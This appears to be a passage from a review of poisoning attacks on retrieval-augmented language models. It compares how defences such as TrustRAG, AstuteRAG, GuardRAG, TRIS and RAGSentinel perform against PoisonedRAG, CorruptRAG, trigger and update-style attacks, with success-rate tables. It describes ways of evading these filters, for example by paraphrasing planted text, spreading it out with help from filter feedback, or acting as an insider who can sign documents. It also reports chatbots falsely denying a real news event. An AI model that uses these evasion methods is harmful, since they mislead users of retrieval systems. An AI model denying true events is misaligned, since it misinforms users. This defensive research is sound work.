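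However, *PURPOSE* also reports results for its own reconstruction of that CorruptRAG attack, and there the divide disappears. With AstuteRAG on NQ, the ASR was 18% for GPT-5.2 and 20% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On HotpotQA, it was 49% for GPT-5.2, whereas Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 7% with the same model and resolver and an attack of the same name. The teams wrote their own passages and scored answers differently, and Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. Scoring alone seems unlikely to explain the 42-point gap. GPT-5.2's resistance probably depends a good deal on the wording of the planted text, or on how each team rebuilt AstuteRAG.

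In the main test, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the planted passages, answered from them and judged the answers, which could also distort the comparison. The ASR for DeepSeek with AstuteRAG on NQ was 61% with its own passages and ranged from 25% to 56% with passages from other models. A model may be more easily misled by its own writing. But DeepSeek's passages misled Llama even more often, so this can't fully explain the spread.

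Comparisons between attacks are also less reliable because each attack used its own target answers, and some false answers are easier to believe than others. This can't plausibly explain the gap between 11% and 61% for DeepSeek, but it could explain a difference of a few points between two attacks.

### False updates to facts that don't change

Against AstuteRAG, update-style poison did not work best on questions about the present, such as who runs a company, although the logical limit applies most clearly to them. *PURPOSE* sorted the 300 questions into 93 whose answers change over time, 84 about fixed facts that new evidence could revise, and 123 whose answers are fixed by definition or by the scope of the question. Averaged over the five models, the ASRs were about 38% for the first group, 43% for the second and 35% for the third.

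The attack was thus nearly as successful on answers that should not change. Being strict on these questions would block few genuine updates. A resolver could first check whether a later event can change the answer, and require much stronger support for an update if it can't. *PURPOSE* does not try this, and a model might misclassify some questions, but the check would avoid the worst of the trade-off between rejecting false updates and accepting true ones.

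### What it costs to reject true updates

*PURPOSE* tests the resolvers only on false updates. GPT-5.2 with AstuteRAG rejected most of them, but the test can't show whether the system did so because the evidence was weak or because it favours its memory over any new information. An operator would need to know how often the same system accepts true updates of the same form.

*KARLA* (2026) provides some evidence that a model can fail to use updated information even when there is no attack. Facts in a knowledge base were changed, and the model was given the changed entries in its prompt. Accuracy was 89.1% for the least popular group of entities but 77.8% for the most popular. The model sometimes gave the answer it had memorised instead of the one in the new entry. The risk of an outdated answer is therefore higher for well-known subjects, on which the model is most confident.

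An example outside the laboratory came on 3 January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The magazine Wired asked four AI services why it had happened. Gary Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* quotes ChatGPT's reply that the capture "didn't happen" and Perplexity's suggestion that the claim came from misinformation. Claude and Gemini answered correctly. According to Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT zaprzeczał inwazji na Wenezuelę. Sztuczna inteligencja w chaosie* (2026), Claude could search the web, and Gemini cited 15 sources.

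ChatGPT probably gave Wired the wrong answer because it hadn't looked for news, rather than because it had weighed the news badly. Other users' experience is closer to conflict resolution. Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reports that when users offered screenshots of the news as proof, chatbots dismissed them as fake. Some doubt was reasonable, since a screenshot is weak evidence and an attacker might well invent the capture of a president. But these chatbots also asserted that the event had not taken place. If they had said only "I can't confirm this", they would not have misinformed users, who would still have been protected if the report had been false.

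### Dates, provenance and traceability

*PURPOSE* proposes checking where a supposed update comes from, whether its claims can be traced and verified, and whether its dates make sense, but it doesn't test any of these checks.

A date written in a passage is poor evidence because an attacker can write any date. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added artificial publication dates to search results without changing the content, then asked seven models to rank them. All seven favoured the texts with newer dates, and the average date in the upper half of the rankings moved forward by about 4 to 15 months. A system that favours recent text could therefore even make poisoned passages presented as updates more effective.

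A record of when each document entered the corpus would be harder to falsify. It could expose a page that arrived yesterday with a date from two years ago, but not a false update that arrived yesterday with yesterday's date.

Checking the source has better support, though only for a controlled collection. Yingyan He's 2026 thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, studied a system that answers questions about UK building standards. One experiment added false notices that a 2026 amendment had changed an official value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. All 18 answers presented the false value as current. A typical answer also gave the true value, 800 mm, but attributed it to an older edition. The usual scoring rule counted none of these answers as successful attacks because the true value still appeared,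 although a builder who followed them would have used the false one.

The thesis then compared defences against a different attack, which planted false relations between entities. One defence, a provenance filter, accepted text only from a list of approved documents and verified their files with digital fingerprints. Another used NLI to check each answer against the evidence it cited.

| Defence | ASR | Refusals under attack | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
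|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Provenance filter | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| NLI check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |

The provenance filter worked because the planted documents weren't on the list, regardless of their content. The NLI check almost never found the support it needed, so it refused most questions, including honest ones. In the main experiments it returned only neutral verdicts, so its low ASR came from refusing to answer rather than from detecting false text.

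The filter's weakness is that it cannot tell a forged amendment from a genuine one that is missing from the approved list. Yingyan He tested this with a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 when it was in the corpus but not on the approved list, and 16 when it was on the list. At first sight, the filter did not reject anything useful.

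This happened because the filter did not check the short descriptions of entities and their relations that the system, LightRAG, also stores. A language model extracts these descriptions from the documents. The amendment's wording reached the model through them in 14 of the 16 questions where its route could be traced. False text took the same route in both of the attacked questions examined in this way. If the filter also checked the descriptions, it should stop unlisted forgeries more reliably, but it would also withhold every genuine amendment until someone approved it.

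That delay may be acceptable for building standards, where officials publish amendments occasionally and a named body is responsible for them. Even there, the approval process can fail. *RAGShield* (2026), a defence for government documents, requires a valid cryptographic signature before a document can enter the corpus. This blocks outsiders but not an insider who is authorised to sign, so *RAGShield* also compares figures across sources and looks for changes outside authorised periods.

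With k sources, the cross-source check is meant to tolerate up to ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋ compromised ones, or two out of five. Like any majority rule, it has difficulty with news, because when an agency first publishes a new figure, the other four sources may still have the old one. *RAGShield* also calculates the chance of evading every check by multiplying the chances of evading each one, which assumes that the checks are independent. But an insider who can sign documents may also know when changes are allowed, so the real protection could be weaker.

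*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) points out that studies of poisoning mainly use fixed collections rather than continuously updated ones, so they don't measure how long a planted document can affect answers before someone finds and removes it. For update-style poison, that period may matter more than the ASR on any one day, because a false report often becomes easier to refute once other sources have covered the subject.

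The open web has no complete list of approved documents, and real news often starts with a single source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends recording each text's origin and keeping that record from the text's arrival in the corpus to the final answer. It still lists conflicts between sources and how to handle fresh information as open problems.

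## How the filters score in tests run by other teams

Teams that design a defence usually choose the models, attacks and thresholds used to test it. Tests by other teams remove that advantage, but many of those teams are promoting a rival method and have little reason to tune anyone else's. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is the broadest of these tests, and they propose no defence of their own in it.

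### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Seven of the benchmark's 13 attacks, including PoisonedRAG, prompt injection and CorruptRAG, try to make the system give an answer chosen by the attacker. The other six try to make it refuse to answer, three of them only when the question contains a trigger phrase. In each test, GPT-4o-mini answered 100 questions, using five retrieved passages for each. The questions came from NQ, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO, SQuAD and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Zhang and colleagues also built two larger versions of each corpus by adding 5 or 30 passages that support the right answer to each question.

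Three of the seven defences made almost no difference on NQ: a perplexity filter, a filter that deletes passages with unusually long embedding vectors, and rewording the question before retrieval. For the other four, each cell in the table gives robust accuracy, then ASR, averaged over the seven target-answer attacks. InstructRAG tells the model to explain how the passages support its answer, and to use its own knowledge if the passages don't help.

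| Defence | NQ | NQ with 5 extra correct passages | NQ with 30 extra correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% / 78% | 69% / 18% | 89% / 7% |
| InstructRAG | 45% / 50% | 85% / 13% | 91% / 6% |
| AstuteRAG | 40% / 52% | 85% / 9% | 93% / 6% |
| RobustRAG | 43% / 27% | 74% / 7% | 80% / 4% |
| TrustRAG | 71% / 4% | 71% / 5% | 71% / 4% |

On the original corpus, where planted passages fill most of the retrieved set, only TrustRAG blocks nearly all of the attacker's target answers. But its accuracy stays at 71% regardless of how much correct evidence the corpus contains. With 30 extra passages per question, it is 18 percentage points less accurate than using no defence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA also stays the same, at 59% on both the original corpus and the largest one.

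TrustRAG's clustering stage deleted 91% to 100% of the benign passages retrieved from the largest NQ corpus, so the model had to answer mostly from parametric knowledge. The test is harsh because GPT-4o-mini wrote all the extra passages and each begins with the question, as PoisonedRAG texts do. Few real corpora contain 30 such passages on one question.

Phantom, a trigger attack, almost never got a planted passage retrieved from NQ, HotpotQA or MS-MARCO, so tests of it also show how TrustRAG affects more ordinary retrieved sets. TrustRAG deleted 26%, 31% and 50% of the clean passages, compared with the 15%, 18% and 29% that Zhou and colleagues reported. Accuracy was 82%, 59% and 69%, compared with at least 97% without the defence. That gap probably overstates how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues excluded questions that the undefended system declined to answer.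 With randomly chosen questions, Quan and colleagues found an average clean accuracy of 74% for TrustRAG and 76% for the undefended system.

Attacks that cause refusals were easier to stop. The three that need no trigger phrase succeeded on 59% to 87% of NQ questions without a defence, but on at most 8% with InstructRAG, AstuteRAG or TrustRAG. These defences let the model fall back on what it already knows, and a passage that only discourages an answer contains no false fact to compete with that knowledge. One of the three attacks still succeeded 53% of the time against RobustRAG, which processes each passage separately.

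### Outside scores for the main filters

The next table collects results for PoisonedRAG on NQ. Dashes mark figures that the tests do not report for these questions.

| Defence | Test | Model | Poison in the retrieved set | ASR without and with the defence | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | nearly all of 5 | 62%, 5% | 68% | – |
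| TrustRAG | Quan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 10 | 38%, 9% | 80% | 81% |
| AstuteRAG | Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | nearly all of 5 | 62%, 58% | 39% | – |
| AstuteRAG | Quan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 10 | 38%, 14% | 71% | 80% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 of 10 | 22%, 14% | 85% | – |
| ReliabilityRAG | Jiao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 40%, 37% | 65% | – |
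| ReliabilityRAG | Jiao and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 3 of 10 | 68%, 14% | 76% | – |
| ReliabilityRAG | Jiao and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 5 of 10 | 80%, 30% | 66% | – |

TrustRAG's 9% with Llama 3.1 matches what Zhou and colleagues measured for that model with one planted text. Its average in Quan and colleagues' tests was higher, at 16% across three models and three question sets.

ReliabilityRAG works well with three planted passages and badly with five, much as its theory predicts. With five among ten, it raised GPT-4o's average ASR over three question sets from 31% to 41% and lowered accuracy from 69% to 60%. Many of the attacks failed when GPT-4o could read all the passages, but the contradiction graph can leave it only the planted ones. Without the filter, attacks succeeded much more often against Llama 2, so the graph still helped, cutting its average ASR from 81% to 40%. Shen and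 colleagues had not tested more than four injections among ten passages.

The outside evidence on the Attention-Variance Filter comes from *InceptionRAG*. With the filter on, earlier attacks had an ASR of at most 16.7% on NQ. This is close to the average of about 15% that Choudhary and colleagues found with Wikipedia passages, and higher than their 5% on NQ with Google passages. *InceptionRAG* proposes its own attack, so making the older attacks look strong would not have helped its case.

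The older attacks also got past the filter up to 51.6% of the time, whereas Choudhary and colleagues reported that it missed the poisoned passage in 14% of cases, counting only attacks that had succeeded without the filter. A planted passage with little influence on the answer should draw little attention and pass through harmlessly, which may explain much of the difference. Neither of the outside figures measures how often the filter deletes unpoisoned passages.

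Quan and colleagues tested another attention-based defence, CrAM, which reduces the model's attention to passages it rates as less credible. With one PoisonedRAG text among ten passages, CrAM lowered the average ASR only from 43% to 34%. Unlike the Attention-Variance Filter, CrAM does not look for passages that draw unusual attention, so this result is little evidence of how well that filter works.

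The benchmark and the papers on GuardRAG, TRIS and RAGSentinel report no independent scores for SeCon-RAG, Sparse Document Attention RAG or RADAR. These four works also omit the Attention-Variance Filter, so they do not directly compare it with a contradiction check.

### Why the results disagree

The number of poisoned passages affects the scores most. AstuteRAG looks useful when one passage in ten is poisoned and almost useless when poisoned passages fill the set. Methods that look for groups work better against many poisoned passages than against one.

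The retriever's similarity measure can determine whether the poison reaches the model at all. Phantom had an ASR of 0% on NQ when the retriever used cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so any defence would look perfect in that test. The ASR was 97% with the dot product, which rewards longer vectors. Placing the poison directly among the passages avoids this problem, but the unpoisoned passages still affect the result. Quan and colleagues measured an ASR of 40% for undefended Mistral-7B with one PoisonedRAG text among ten on NQ, while Choudhary and colleagues had measured 9.2% using passages from Google.

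Attack success also depends on which model writes the planted texts and which model reads them. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of NQ questions when GPT-4o-mini wrote and read the planted texts, and on 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote them. In the same benchmark, 94% of prompt injections worked on GPT-4o-mini and 65% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Tests that use templated attack texts can make a filter look better than it is. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) measured an ASR of 2% on NQ for TrustRAG with its language-model check turned off. They used PoisonedRAG texts that repeat the question with little change. In a separate test with the check turned on, the ASR was 20% when the planted texts paraphrased the question, and 30% when the false statements also varied in wording. Those two figures come from only 30 questions each, but Zhou and colleagues also found that varied wording helps the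 attacker.

A score usually reflects one threshold, which may not suit the new test. The benchmark's perplexity filter deleted no clean passages on NQ and missed every PoisonedRAG text, so a stricter setting would have caught more poisoned text but also deleted some clean text. Bin Munir and colleagues tried several settings for RobustRAG on 30 HotpotQA questions. Requiring a keyword to appear in a fifth of the answers instead of a majority lowered the ASR from 13% to 3% and raised robust accuracy from 53% to 67%.

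The majority setting had an accuracy of only 5% in their larger test on 100 HotpotQA questions, a conflict they report but could not resolve. Their version of RobustRAG uses simple rules to take keywords directly from the passages, whereas the original takes them from the model's separate answers. They also describe TrustRAG as ranking passages by a learned trust score, but the system by Zhou and colleagues uses clustering instead. An outside test may therefore measure a rebuilt defence that differs from the published one.

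### GuardRAG: treating close agreement as suspicious

GuardRAG, TRIS and RAGSentinel all add new signals, but none uses attention weights and only TRIS checks for contradictions. Their ablations, in which the designers remove one part at a time, can therefore show whether filters in general complement each other, but not whether attention-based filtering and contradiction checking do.

GuardRAG chooses which cluster to delete as follows:

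1. It retrieves ten passages instead of five and removes near-copies.
2. It finds the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and sets a threshold in the middle of the largest gap.
3. It groups passages that lie closer together than the threshold. If the threshold is above 0.702, it groups nothing.
4. It scores every group of three or more and deletes the one with the highest score:

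suspicion = relevance to the question × log(size + 1) / (average distance from the group's centre)

If the sorted distances are 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.80, the largest gap runs from 0.35 to 0.74. The threshold is therefore about 0.55, and the three closest passages can form a group. Jiao and colleagues report that attacks with five planted PoisonedRAG texts had average success rates of 4% on HotpotQA, 1% on NQ and 8% on MS-MARCO across six models.

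Their ablation used Llama 2 13B on HotpotQA with three planted texts. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the ASR only from 76% to 74%. Grouping and deletion alone cut it to 8%, with 60% accuracy. Combining them with the wider retrieval gave an ASR of 3% and 86% accuracy. The two parts complement each other because deletion removes the planted texts and the wider retrieval replaces the evidence lost with them.

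GuardRAG is less accurate when legitimate passages agree with each other. Without an attack, its accuracy fell from 90% to 72% when the retrieved set contained several paraphrases of a correct passage. The filter deleted an average of 3.6 passages per question in that test. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that a few planted passages may leave a pattern too weak to detect.

The testers tried to evade GuardRAG by splitting five planted texts into two groups with different wording, but the attack still succeeded only 6% of the time. GuardRAG can remove only one cluster of texts, yet it deleted 99% of the planted ones, so nearly all of them must still have clustered together. A stronger attack used feedback from the filter to spread the texts out, and it succeeded 23% of the time.

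### TRIS: clustering, wording and consistency

TRIS normally starts with 50 retrieved passages and applies up to three filters. The first computes new embeddings with a second encoder, divides the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second deletes passages whose opening words closely repeat the question. In the third, a language model answers the question without using the passages, then checks each passage separately and deletes any that strongly contradicts its answer, unless there is evidence of a genuine update.

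Bin Munir and colleagues tested every combination with five planted texts per NQ question. The last column shows the ASR for a version of PoisonedRAG that is optimised against the retriever and doesn't repeat the question word for word.

| Filters | Ordinary PoisonedRAG | Optimised PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 74% |
| Clustering | 33% | 57% |
| Wording | 4% | 71% |
| Consistency | 68% | 71% |
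| Clustering and wording | 3% | 53% |
| Clustering and consistency | 11% | 28% |
| Wording and consistency | 3% | 68% |
| All three | 9% | 28% |

Clustering and the consistency check work better together. The consistency check does almost nothing alone, probably because it misses some planted passages and even one of these can mislead the model. After clustering has removed some of the planted passages, the check halves the remaining ASR for the optimised attack. This is the best evidence in these three papers that a contradiction check can strengthen a defence that uses a different kind of signal.

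Adding a filter can also weaken the defence. Against ordinary PoisonedRAG, adding the consistency check to the other two filters raises the ASR from 3% to 9% on NQ and from 12% to 31% on HotpotQA. Bin Munir and colleagues think this happens because the check deletes unpoisoned passages that are worded differently from what the model learned in training. They recommend using the check only when the first two filters disagree.

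The wording filter also accounts for most of the low scores in the first column, and it is easy to evade. When the planted texts paraphrased the question, almost all of them were still among the 50 retrieved passages, and the ASR on NQ with the first two filters rose to 32%. Adding the consistency check cut the ASR to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. The check took an extra 16 to 19 seconds per question.

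Replacing the second encoder with the retriever's own made no statistically significant difference, so there is little evidence that a second encoder helps. The number of retrieved passages matters far more. With only five, TRIS had an attack success rate of 85% to 93%, because clustering is unreliable on such a small set.

The consistency check also depends on what the model knows. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check made no judgement and kept every passage. The other two filters still removed all 30 planted texts. That test did not include poisoned text written as an update, which the exception for genuine updates could let through even on subjects the model knows well.

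### RAGSentinel: measuring how each passage shifts a model

RAGSentinel looks for passages that affect a model differently from the rest. A separate encoder reads the question alone and then with each passage, and the system records how its internal representation changes. The system limits unusually large changes and subtracts the average, which removes what all the passages have in common. It then finds the geometric median of the remaining vectors z:

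c = the point x that minimises Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

A minority of outliers moves this point much less than it would move an ordinary average. RAGSentinel drops passages that point in a different direction from c or from their nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of the retrieved set.

Quan and colleagues prove that every passage the filter keeps is honest if poisoned passages make up less than half of the set and their vectors are sufficiently separate from those of the honest passages. The second condition is an assumption about the encoder, so the proof does not cover false text that shifts the encoder in the same way as honest text.

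The next table averages results for one PoisonedRAG text among ten passages, over three models and three question sets.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% |
| AstuteRAG | 75% | 69% | 16% |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% |

RAGSentinel lets through the fewest target answers, but TrustRAG gives more correct answers. RAGSentinel probably loses some accuracy because it keeps no more than five of the ten passages. Llama 3.1's accuracy on MS-MARCO fell from 86% to 72% even without an attack, although Quan and colleagues call the loss in the absence of an attack negligible.

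In an ablation of RAGSentinel, every part lowered the attack success rate, and replacing the geometric median with an ordinary average weakened the defence most. But all the parts refine a single measurement, so the result doesn't show that different signals complement each other.

RAGSentinel keeps the ASR below 14% with one or two planted passages among ten, but target answers outnumber correct ones once about four are planted. GuardRAG acts only on groups of three or more, so in principle each method could catch attacks the other misses. However, they would judge the same honest passages in opposite ways, because RAGSentinel counts agreement among passages in their favour, while GuardRAG counts it against them. Neither team tested the two together.
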